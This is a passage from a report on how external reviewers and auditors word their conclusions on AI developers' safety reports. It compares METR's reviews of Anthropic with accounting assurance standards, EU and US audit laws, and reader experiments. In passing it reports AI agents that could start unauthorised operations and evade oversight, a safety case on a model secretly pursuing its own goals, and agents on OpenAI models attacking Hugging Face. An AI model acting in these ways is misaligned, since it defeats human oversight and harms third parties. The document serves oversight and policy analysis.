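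METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that "the evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this". Its agreement relied on its own evaluations of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic also made a counting error. One of the five employees it contacted never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the threshold was not met. METR's original May review described this as miscounting a missing response as a negative one. The correct result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing answer. METR's March review, which discussed the same survey, had stated that all five employees changed their answers to negative ones. The error came to light only in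 correspondence during the next review.

### The recount as a finding

Suppose Anthropic and a reviewer had agreed to check the survey under ISRS 4400, and the reviewer could see the follow-up records. The finding might have been:

> We inspected the 16 survey responses and the record of each follow-up conversation. Eleven respondents chose "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" in the survey, and five chose another answer. According to the records, four of these five later answered "unlikely". The records contain no direct answer from the fifth. The Risk Report states that none of the participants believed the model meets the threshold. Management told us that the fifth respondent "was clearly answering something different".

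METR, which had only summaries, would have had to word the whole result as something that Anthropic told it.

The finding omits METR's judgement of how much the error matters. METR rated the error a significant issue because the company had presented its main evidence inaccurately, but did not think it changed the conclusion. The finding also omits the larger objection that even 16 genuine answers of "unlikely" would have been weak support. The reviewer could report some facts behind that objection, such as the wording of the lowest option, but could not say that they made the survey a poor basis for ruling out danger.

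Somebody would also have needed to choose the right procedure. If the company had already counted the missing answer as a "no" in a spreadsheet, a reviewer who compared the report only with that spreadsheet would have found no exceptions.

### The verdict as a modified conclusion

An accountant would first have to decide which of the company's statements the conclusion covers. The table is based on the assumption that each statement had suitable criteria, but only the first comes close to having them.

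| Statement | Likely conclusion on METR's evidence |
|---|---|
| "None of the 16 participants believed that the model meets the threshold" | Adverse if the engagement covered only this statement, or qualified if it covered the whole description of the evidence |
| "The evidence in this section is adequate to show that the risk is very low" | Adverse |
| "The risk is very low" | Clean |

For the second statement, the adverse conclusion might be:

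> Because of the matters described above, the evidence in the section does not adequately support, in all material respects, the developer's conclusion that the risk is very low, based on the published criteria for evidence.

This wording makes the failure plain but omits METR's conclusion that the risk is very low, so a reader could easily conclude that METR thought the model dangerous. With a clean conclusion on the third statement, readers would learn that the risk is very low but not that the company had failed to show it. The reviewer could give both conclusions, but it would still need criteria for adequate evidence and for "very low".

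The recasting also loses the grade "uncertain", which METR gave to the claim that the model's inability to fully automate research was enough to consider the risk low. METR was uncertain because it doubted the logic, not because of a scope limitation, so more access to Anthropic's files might not have helped.

### Reviews of a draft that changes

A company often revises its report while the reviewer is still reading it, partly in response to the reviewer's comments. The published review may then criticise sentences the company has already removed, or approve text that the company later changes.

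METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's report covers only the last draft. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Because METR gives both sets of numbers, readers know that Anthropic addressed many criticisms, but they cannot see most of the ones that were removed.

In March 2026, METR published one review of the draft it received on 11 February and another of the revision it received on 3 March. Because of the revision, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues, which it lists in an appendix. METR (2026) advised readers to use the review of the February draft because it covered the report as first received.

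In May, METR based an updated review on changes that it only expected Anthropic to make. It assumed that the company would disclose the missing survey answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR wrote in the updated review that it had no issues with the presentation of the evidence, though it had raised a significant one in the original. Someone who read only the updated summary could conclude that Anthropic had presented the survey correctly from the start. METR again recommended the original review, and promised a further one if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

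An accountant would normally ask the company to correct the error and then sign a dated report on the final text, so that the conclusion matches the document. However, readers may then never learn about the error, which is useful evidence of how carefully the company prepares its reports. METR's paired reviews preserve that evidence, but readers must work out which review applies to the version they are reading. A developer could make this easier by giving each draft a version number and keeping the reviewed draft online beside the final one.

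Reviews can also rely on private correspondence. In March, METR marked some issues as resolved because Anthropic had given it more information. In one case, METR had wanted an explanation for a change in the model's behaviour. Anthropic supplied one, and METR dropped the objection without publishing the explanation. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR, but they cannot judge it themselves.

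### Other forms of review

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested their internal models, collected non-public information about how the companies use and monitor AI, and wrote a private report for each company before the public one. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly" had what they needed to start small unauthorised operations, but could not make those operations highly robust.

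The work resembles a direct engagement, because METR made its own assessment rather than checking a statement by the companies. It covers the companies from 16 February to 16 March, whereas each earlier review covered a report about particular models. Reviewing a company over a period suits non-capability safety information, since staffing, oversight and incident handling are features of the company and last longer than any one model.

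METR placed a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, stating that, except where noted in the report, the companies redacted no additional information that was "important to our conclusions". METR calls a statement that would have to disclose an exception "qualified", as accountants do. The redaction statement is the closest METR comes to a standard sentence. If METR notes no exception, readers can infer that it considered every unmentioned redaction unimportant to its conclusions.

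Reviewers can also work with little help from the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

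Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its safety case, so the reviewers set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the company had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it only as research.

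One of the reviewers' observations could serve almost unchanged as a finding in an agreed-upon procedures report. Google DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for this evidence and found no formal threat modelling and no worked examples. They then went beyond a finding and argued that the claim was wrong, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code, without anyone needing a special ability to hide their actions. The reviewers reported that their concerns "materially affect" the safety case's scope and its usefulness for decisions.

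An uninvited review can be shorter. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* considers whether a later Anthropic model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It agrees with Anthropic that this is unlikely, "based on the public evidence provided". The phrase gives the basis for the conclusion in the same sentence as the conclusion, where readers are most likely to notice it.

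None of METR's three reviews of Anthropic claims an assurance level or cites an assurance standard, although the AI Assurance Levels were published before two of them. METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report also does neither. Barrett and colleagues follow a named method, Assurance 2.0, but it comes from safety engineering. It involves building and challenging a structured argument until no credible doubts remain that could change the conclusion.

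### Who controls the text

Anthropic checked METR's March and May reviews for sensitive information under a nondisclosure agreement. It also had a general right to veto their publication because the process was still a pilot. METR disclosed the check and the veto, and wrote that it wanted to limit future checks to redactions. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic made no redactions in May.

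In May, Anthropic allowed METR to publish a review that called the company's evidence inadequate, so it was evidently willing to tolerate some criticism. But METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, and readers cannot know how the company would have responded to a review that did not. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the work, that it was reviewing the report. This was a useful safeguard because outsiders could have asked what had happened to the review if the company had vetoed it.

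The Frontier Risk Report reversed this arrangement. The four companies had no right to approve the public text, but each could leave the project without any announcement until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company took part and withdrew. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting detail was left out without any note.

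METR also acknowledged softer pressures, since it relies on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a customer choosing a supplier might want them.

In October 2026, Reuters described negotiations over future reviews. Anthropic's chief executive had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said the companies were considering having their own staff observe the evaluators at work. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's position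 towards some evaluators appeared to have changed.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while they build a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

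These replies leave the companies considerable control. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluation firm may not publish confidential information in its report without the AI company's consent. If the number of unlogged incidents counts as confidential, the company can remove a damaging finding even if it has no right to approve the report as a whole. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk.

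That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how agents running on OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. They had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The reviewers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting.

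A reviewer following ISAE 3000 could not let the company delete a qualification or an adverse conclusion. In a voluntary engagement, however, the company can usually keep the whole report private, so the public may never learn of a qualified conclusion even though the reviewer complied with the standard.

### What a review should disclose

The experience so far suggests a fairly short list of disclosures that would help readers judge any review, whether or not it follows a standard:

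- the date or version number of the document that the reviewer examined
- each right the company had to veto, approve, redact or comment on the review, and whether it used that right
- the number of redactions in both the company's report and the review, with the general subject of each and the reason for it
- whether any of the missing information affected the reviewer's conclusions
- the subject of any objection that the reviewer dropped because of private information
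- any changes in emphasis or tone that followed the company's comments
- requests for access that the company refused or met late
- whether a company could withdraw without notice, and whether any did.

METR already provides much of this. The fourth item needs some care because a fact that does not affect the reviewer's conclusions may still matter to users. For example, METR might not need a developer's incident count to judge whether an AI agent could escape oversight, but a business customer could want it for other reasons. Disclosing the subject of every redaction would therefore be safer than mentioning only the redactions the reviewer considers important.

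Redactions can remove only what the company put in its report. In March and May 2026, METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out information it had shared only in private. A report with no redactions can still omit most of the relevant facts, so the reviewer should state whether it considered such omissions.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Since April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of its board, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The version that took effect in July states that the company aims to have credible, independent outsiders review these reports. At the policy's threshold for highly capable models, Anthropic plans to have at least one reviewer who is expert, experienced, and "credible, candid and disinterested".

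Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. The Trust had not requested an external review of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). SecureBio's review covers only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so any description of the August report as externally reviewed should name that chapter.

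### Free-form verdicts or standard wording?

The main argument for free-form verdicts is that a safety report is largely an argument, and a reviewer has to be able to say where it fails. METR argued that AI could speed up research without fully automating it, and Barrett and colleagues objected that an ordinary coding error can cause severe harm. Neither criticism is about a wrong number or a missing record. An expert writing freely can also agree with a conclusion but reject the evidence for it and recommend better evidence. METR suggested that Anthropic add a "less than 1%" option to its survey and ask more people, which would probably improve the next report more than an adverse conclusion would.

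Free-form verdicts are harder to compare, even when they come from the same reviewer. A regulator with reports from five reviewers would have to work out whether "agree", "mostly agree" and "no major concerns" mean different things. A company's press office could also quote only the most favourable sentence from a long review. It could quote the agreement in the May review and leave out the comment that the evidence was inadequate.

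Standard wording also lets readers draw conclusions from what a report leaves out. If a limited assurance report on incident figures contains no qualification, the reviewer has done enough work for meaningful assurance and knows of no uncorrected material error. METR's May review doesn't mention Anthropic's staffing or board meetings, but readers can't infer anything from that because METR had no duty to examine them.

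ISAE 3000 permits long reports, in which the reviewer adds detailed findings and recommendations to the standard conclusion, provided that they are clearly separate from it. For the survey, a reviewer could give a standard conclusion on whether the company had described its method and counted the answers correctly. The reviewer could then argue in its own words, under a separate heading, that answers from 16 employees whose lowest option was "less than 50%" could not show that the risk was very low.

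## Assurance wording for platform safety and for audits required by law

Accountants have already used their standard wording on one technology company's safety figures, which covered content moderation (finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules). European law now requires assurance on similar matters every year, and Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028.

### EY's opinion on Meta's moderation figures

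Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes quarterly figures on how it enforces its content rules. In August 2020 it promised an independent audit of these figures in a post by Sarang (2020), *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*. The accounting firm EY did its testing between October 2021 and March 2022, according to the timeline in Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023). Meta published the result, which covered a single quarter's figures, on 17 May 2022, 21 months after its promise.

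EY's opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). EY calls its work an examination, follows the AICPA's attestation standards and gives reasonable assurance. It concludes that two statements by Meta's management "are fairly stated, in all material respects":

- Meta had suitable controls over the preparation of its enforcement report on 31 December 2021, based on a widely used framework for internal control.
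- Meta calculated the figures for October to December 2021 according to its own definitions.

There are five kinds of figure. The last column gives the results for hate speech on Facebook.

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Estimated share of all content views that showed violating content | 0.02% to 0.03% |
| Content actioned | Pieces of content that Meta removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on | 17.4 million |
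| Proactive rate | Share of actioned content that Meta found before a user reported it | 95.9% |
| Appealed content | Pieces of content for which users appealed against Meta's action | 769,800 |
| Restored content | Pieces of content that Meta put back or uncovered | 293,000 |

EY gives no opinion on Meta's enforcement policies or on how Meta identifies, labels and acts on violating content. It also excludes the rest of the quarterly report and an appendix in which Meta describes its methods at length.

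These exclusions affect what readers can conclude from the figures. Meta's proactive rate of 95.9% for hate speech includes only content that Meta acted on, so it does not show that Meta catches nearly all hate speech. A hateful post that nobody found or reported is not counted, much like a serious incident missing from an AI developer's log.

Prevalence partly fills this gap. Meta takes a sample of all content views and has at least two people label each item, and a third settles disagreements. But the labels are among the things EY excluded. If Meta's staff consistently failed to recognise hate speech in one language, the published prevalence would be too low, and EY could still be right that Meta had calculated it properly.

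A clean opinion also leaves readers to judge the results. Meta restored 54.1 million pieces of content on Facebook that it had treated as spam. EY's opinion covers that count but not whether it reflects an acceptable number of mistakes.

EY's opinion on Meta's controls may leave readers unsure whether it covers how the controls operated, a problem that a developer and its reviewer could easily avoid. Meta asserted that the controls were suitably designed, implemented, operated and monitored, and EY planned its work to find out whether they operated effectively. But EY described them in its opinion only as "suitably designed".

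The location of the criteria is also unclear. Meta's statement places the definitions of the metrics in an appendix, but the document's only appendix is the one EY excluded. The statement itself has one or two sentences on each metric, and some important counting rules appear only in the appendix. For example, if Meta removes a post with four photos, it counts five pieces of content on Facebook but only one on Instagram. Readers need that rule to compare the two services, but they cannot tell from the document whether EY checked the counts against it.

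Meta calculates each metric at least twice, using its measurement system and separate validation scripts, and compares the results, according to its *CSER 02 Assessment Scope* (2022). An AI developer could adopt a similar control by calculating its incident figures from both the incident log and engineering tickets, which would give the reviewer something to test besides the final number.

Copying EY's exclusions would be riskier. Suppose a reviewer concludes that a developer correctly counted its 48 serious incidents, but gives no opinion on how staff decided which incidents were serious. The developer could halve its count by labelling fewer incidents as serious and still receive a clean opinion. The reviewer should either test a sample of the labels, including some for incidents staff considered minor, or state the exclusion beside the conclusion.

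### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their compliance with the act's obligations and with any codes of conduct they have joined. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits.

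The regulation requires reasonable assurance, which it defines as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". A platform could not satisfy it with limited assurance or agreed-upon procedures. The auditor gives a separate conclusion on each obligation, using one of three labels:

| Conclusion | When the auditor uses it |
|---|---|
| Positive | The platform complied |
| Positive with comments | The platform complied, but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or suggests improvements that do not affect the conclusion |
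| Negative | The platform did not comply |

The auditor then combines these conclusions into an overall opinion on the legal obligations, and gives a separate opinion on each code of conduct and crisis protocol. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor has no equivalent of the accountant's "except for", so a platform that fails one obligation gets the same overall opinion as one that fails all of them.

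This makes negative opinions likely even for platforms that mostly comply. Suppose an auditor assesses 40 obligations, and the platform has an independent 98% chance of meeting each. The chance that it meets all 40 is:

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

The platform would therefore receive a negative overall opinion more than half the time. Readers will usually learn more from the individual conclusions.

### Failures, vague duties and missing evidence

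Three invented conclusions show how an auditor could word the difficult cases under these rules. In the first, a video platform has left some of the posts it removed out of its public moderation figures. The auditor must have set a materiality threshold for each obligation, in words or numbers, and must disclose it. The conclusion might be:

> Our conclusion is negative because the platform's transparency report omitted 9% of removals, above our materiality threshold of 5%. We recommend that the platform compare its figures with its moderation logs within three months. We expect this to reduce the omission to less than 5%.

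The recommendation must include a timeframe, and if the auditor suggests specific measures, it must explain how they would affect the result relative to the threshold. If the platform broke the rule for only part of the year, the auditor must document that too.

Some of the act's obligations are much vaguer. For example, platforms must take appropriate and proportionate measures to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission advises auditors to assess compliance in steps, by finding out how minors use the service, whether it has tools to check users' ages and whether those tools work, and whether the platform can detect people who try to harm minors.

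The auditor bases its criteria on the benchmarks that the platform itself uses to monitor compliance. If the platform meets its benchmark but the auditor thinks the benchmark needs remarks, the regulation's introductory text calls for a conclusion such as this:

> Our conclusion is positive with comments. The platform met its benchmark of checking the age of every new user. The benchmark does not cover accounts opened before 2025, and we recommend that the platform extend its checks to them.

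A company with undemanding benchmarks may therefore still get a favourable label, although readers can see the auditor's criticism. If a benchmark is so weak that meeting it would not satisfy the law, the auditor's proper course is less clear. "Negative" seems the better choice, because the conclusion has to be about the legal obligation.

The auditor also designs its methods without the platform's influence, and for some duties it must look beyond the platform's procedures. When the auditor assesses a platform's measures to reduce the risks it poses to society, it must analyse whether those measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". This is close to the adequacy review that Homewood and colleagues distinguish from a compliance review.

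The third case is missing evidence. Platforms must give auditors access to the data, staff, premises and test systems they need. If an auditor still cannot reach reasonable assurance, it must explain why in its report:

> We give no conclusion on whether the platform properly disclosed how its recommendation system works. The platform had deleted its test records for January to April, and we found no adequate substitute.

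A missing conclusion has an odd effect on the overall opinion. If every other conclusion is "positive", the auditor cannot give a positive overall opinion, because that requires a positive conclusion on every obligation. But if one of the others is "positive with comments" and none is negative, the conditions, read literally, allow an overall opinion of "positive with comments". The auditor could instead explain why it cannot give an overall opinion, which would be safer for readers.

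The regulation also requires auditors to justify their sample sizes, attach their contract with the platform and describe any change to the methods they had planned. Readers of voluntary reviews often cannot find out this information.

### What Illinois requires the auditor to report

Illinois is the only one of the three American states with frontier AI safety laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual audit of developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must commission the audits from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

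The auditor's report has to include:

- a description of whether the developer "has substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act
- any material deviations, with an explanation and the reasons for them, and any recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to be responsible and given them enough authority
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
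- the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor examined
- the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results".

The act requires an audit consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not specify a level of assurance. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to standards for auditing financial statements, whereas EY used the separate attestation standards for Meta's moderation figures.

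The audit report must describe whether the developer substantially complied, which a list of findings from agreed-upon procedures would not do by itself. Limited assurance might meet this requirement if a court or regulator accepted "nothing came to our attention" as an answer. But the American restrictions on limited assurance cover both compliance with laws and internal control, so an accountant would probably have to give reasonable assurance. An auditor who is not an accountant would have more freedom, so two developers could end up with reports of quite different strength.

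"Substantially complied" is not defined either. The act seems to allow an auditor to find substantial compliance and still list material deviations, much like a qualified conclusion. For example, developers must publish the justification for a material change to their safety framework within 30 days. An auditor might write:

> In our opinion, the developer substantially complied with Section 10 in 2028, except that it published the justification for its June framework change after 52 days.

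Section 10 covers a lot of safety information that is not about model capabilities. The developer must publish and comply with a safety framework on ten topics, including governance, the security of model weights and the response to critical incidents. Although the law sets the topics, the developer writes most of the commitments, so an auditor may face the same promises to "consider" an action "as appropriate" that make voluntary frameworks hard to test.

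The section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, or whether the developer follows its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Because the audit covers the whole section, an auditor would have grounds to check claims in a developer's safety report even if they are not in its framework.

It is less clear whether the audit covers incident reporting. Section 15 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the auditor is required to assess a different section. The auditor could still examine incidents through the developer's framework. The act lets developers comply through equivalent federal rules only if those rules require audits of incident reporting, so legislators may have expected the Illinois audit to include it.

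Developers must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a high-level summary, within 30 days of receiving it. They may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. A developer therefore cannot withhold an unfavourable report entirely, though the summary it writes could be more flattering than the report.

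The auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may require the auditor to read material on site and may restrict notes and copies. Accountants must keep a record of the evidence behind their conclusions, so the two sides would need to agree on how to do this, perhaps by storing the auditor's working papers on the developer's premises.

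Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The act does not expressly address consulting work. Under the more specific European rules, platforms should avoid auditors that have, for instance, helped develop the relevant internal controls. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. The law leaves time to build one, but its first auditors will have to settle many questions of wording themselves.

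### California's rules for auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Both deal mainly with who may do the work.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one, and it prescribes no form of audit report or assurance level. Designated organisations must report to the state each year on their own methods, funding and governance, rather than on the developers they have examined.

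The law may still influence wording. The agency must, as far as practicable, align its procedures and criteria with existing audit and assurance standards, partly to make results more comparable. It could rely on this requirement to ask applicants which kinds of conclusion they give. If someone claimed in court that a developer's AI system had caused harm, the developer could also cite an audit, since an audit under a standard identified by the agency would be relevant but not conclusive evidence.

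AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor must give the audited company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. Licensed accountants are exempt from some reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions.

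That statement describes the auditor's conduct. An auditor could include it in a report with a strong, weak or highly critical opinion, so it is not a sign that the developer passed.

### What voluntary reviews can borrow

The most useful idea from the European rules is a separate conclusion on each obligation. Suppose a developer's framework has 30 commitments, and 22 have criteria that a reviewer can test. The reviewer could conclude that the developer met 19, met two with comments and failed one, then list the eight it did not assess. A customer worried about stolen model weights could look up the conclusions on the security commitments. A single conclusion on compliance with the whole framework would not show which commitment the developer failed.

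The reviewer would do better not to borrow the rule that one failure makes the overall opinion negative, because in a voluntary review it would give developers a reason to remove difficult commitments before the work begins. The labels would also need an assurance level beside them, because "positive" means reasonable assurance only where the law defines it that way. A reviewer giving limited assurance could still word the conclusion on each commitment in the negative form.

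Developers could follow Meta's example by printing each figure with its definition and period, so that readers can tell what the reviewer's conclusion covers. The counting rules should appear in the part of the report that is under review.

Legal criteria are harder to transfer, but the difference is smaller than it appears, because European auditors work largely from the platform's benchmarks and Illinois auditors will work largely from the developer's framework. The law adds a minimum list of subjects, so a company cannot leave one out because its record on it is poor.

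Voluntary reviews also come with no duty to give the reviewer access, publish the results or repeat the review. Under the European rules, the period covered by each audit must begin where the previous one ended, so a platform cannot skip a bad year. A developer that arranges its own review can choose a good quarter and publish nothing about the next.

The developer could give up some of that freedom before the work starts. It could announce the reviewer, the period and the commitments under review, and promise to publish the full report within 30 days, whatever the conclusion, with an explanation of every redaction. Meta did part of this with its public promise in 2020. A contract that let the reviewer publish the report if the developer did not would be stronger.

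## What readers take the wording to mean

The difference between the negative form and a positive opinion is useful only if readers notice it. For more than 20 years, accounting researchers have been testing whether they do. In a typical experiment, the researchers invent a company, give all participants much the same information about it, and randomly vary the accompanying reviewer's report. They then compare how much the groups trust the company's information.

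These experiments concern sustainability and anti-corruption reports, not AI, but some of the material resembles AI safety information that isn't about capabilities. For example, a report on how a company combats bribery may cover its policies, staff training and any confirmed incidents.

### Does the negative form lower confidence?

Readers who pay attention to the reviewer's report generally trust limited assurance less than reasonable assurance. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) compared 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, with 110 experienced auditors. Everyone read a fictitious electronics manufacturer's account of how it had beaten its water-saving target, with an accountant's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance on it. Participants then rated on 11-point scales how confident they were that the account was fairly stated,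 accurate and complete.

The students were less confident with limited assurance than with reasonable assurance (p = 0.003). If the level of assurance made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about 3 times in 1,000. The auditors' confidence fell further. The students were significantly more confident than the auditors with limited assurance (p = 0.040), but the two groups did not differ significantly with reasonable assurance.

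The auditors' ratings are a benchmark because auditors know how much work each level involves, though the ratings aren't necessarily right. An AI company's customers might likewise understand that limited assurance is weaker and still expect too much of it.

In *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance on Financial Analysts' Decisions*, Quick and Yalçin (2025) tested how 116 Turkish financial analysts responded to limited and reasonable assurance conclusions on the anti-corruption section of a fictitious construction group's sustainability report. On a scale from 1 to 7, the analysts' average trust in that section was 4.74 with limited assurance and 5.34 with reasonable assurance (p = 0.011).

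The level of assurance had no significant effect on what the analysts said they would do. Their average likelihood of buying the group's shares was 4.48 with limited assurance and 4.47 with reasonable assurance. Investors may give the higher level more weight when asked about it than when making decisions. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 75% of investors said that assurance at the level of a financial audit would do most to raise their confidence in sustainability reporting. PwC, an accounting firm that sells such assurance, ran the survey.

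The effect of the wording on analysts also depended on who did the review. When the firm that audited the group's accounts also reviewed its anti-corruption section, trust was about the same with limited assurance (5.17) as with reasonable assurance (5.13). When a different audit firm did the review, trust was 4.30 with limited assurance and 5.57 with reasonable assurance. Readers may therefore overlook the word "limited" when an AI developer's financial auditor signs the report.

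### Experiments that found no difference

In *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance on the believability*, Sheldon and Jenkins (2020) analysed answers from 153 American adults, recruited online, who had recently bought shares but did not trade for a living. Each participant read a fictitious drinks company's greenhouse gas figures, which were about 60% better or worse than the industry average. The figures came with limited, reasonable or no assurance.

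The table gives the average believability of the company's report on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Company's emissions | No assurance | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than average | 1.44 | 2.08 | 1.65 |
| Worse than average | 2.10 | 1.40 | 1.94 |

Neither difference between limited and reasonable assurance was statistically significant. Each group had only 18 to 33 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

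*Assurance of sustainability reports* (Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, 2009) found that assurance made environmental and social information seem more reliable, but the level of assurance made no overall difference. The participants were non-professional investors in Australia, according to *The impact of corporate social responsibility assurance on investor decisions*. Quick and Yalçin also cite *Understanding assurance services reports* (Roebuck, Simnett and Ho, 2000) as evidence that users do not understand the different levels.

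Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett (2003), in *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance*, got a more mixed result. Reviewers around the world then had four main ways of expressing "moderate" assurance, a common name for the lower level: the negative form, a positive statement, a positive statement with a paragraph on its limits, and an opinion on the procedures. Sheldon and Jenkins report that shareholders could distinguish three of the four tested versions from high assurance, including the negative form.

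Professional training does not fully explain these conflicting results, because the MBA students noticed the difference and the online participants did not. Attention may explain more, since Bhaskar and colleagues quizzed participants on the assurance level and made them retry after a wrong answer. They also asked how confident participants were "given the assurance report" they had just read. Sheldon and Jenkins did not exclude people who misunderstood the level, and their main questions were about the company's report.

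Quick and Yalçin's data support this explanation. They excluded 121 of their 237 analysts for failing questions about whether the company had obtained assurance and from whom. With those analysts included, the overall effect of the assurance level was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.466). The remaining analysts had at least noticed that there was a review and who had done it, but many customers of an AI company will read its safety report less carefully.

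### What readers assume without a review

Many readers assume that somebody has checked a company's figures even if nobody has. Sheldon and Jenkins asked the 67 participants who saw no assurance how far anyone had verified the emissions figures. Sixty-two of them (92.5%) thought there had been some verification, and 52 (77.6%) thought at least a moderate amount. The question may have encouraged this answer, since it asked about the "extent" of verification, but participants could have chosen "No Verification".

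Professionals make similar mistakes. Of Quick and Yalçin's 237 analysts, 84 (35%) answered incorrectly when asked whether the company had obtained assurance on its anti-corruption report. Among the analysts who saw no assurance, only 23 of 52 passed the checks. All the analysts were told that a large firm had audited the corporate group's financial statements for six years, so some may have assumed that the audit also covered the anti-corruption section.

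Readers could make the same mistake about an AI developer. If a developer has audited accounts, a certificate for its data security and an outside review of one chapter of its risk report, a reader could easily assume that someone has also checked its incident figures. Sheldon and Jenkins ask whether companies should have to state when they provide no assurance. A developer could do this voluntarily by printing "not externally reviewed" beside each figure that no outsider has examined.

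### Does a sentence contrasting the two levels help?

If a report contrasts the two levels of assurance, readers can learn that the other level exists and how the work differs. American limited assurance reports already include the statement that a review is "substantially less in scope than an examination". Reasonable assurance reports usually do not mention the lower level.

In an earlier experiment that Sheldon and Jenkins discuss, researchers varied the assurance level and whether the report contained a contrasting sentence. They also measured how much each participant knew about assurance.

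| Reports with a contrasting sentence | Who could tell the levels apart |
|---|---|
| Neither | Nobody reliably |
| Limited assurance only (the usual practice) | Better-informed readers |
| Both levels | Better-informed and less-informed readers |

This may partly explain why Sheldon and Jenkins's participants did not distinguish the levels, since only the limited assurance report contrasted them. The MBA students noticed the difference under much the same arrangement, but they had to answer questions about the level correctly before giving their ratings.

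Contrasting sentences have the best experimental support of any addition to the standard wording, and they take little effort to write. They may matter most when one report contains conclusions at both levels of assurance. The reviewer could include a contrasting sentence in each conclusion, so that a reader who turns straight to one learns that the other level exists.

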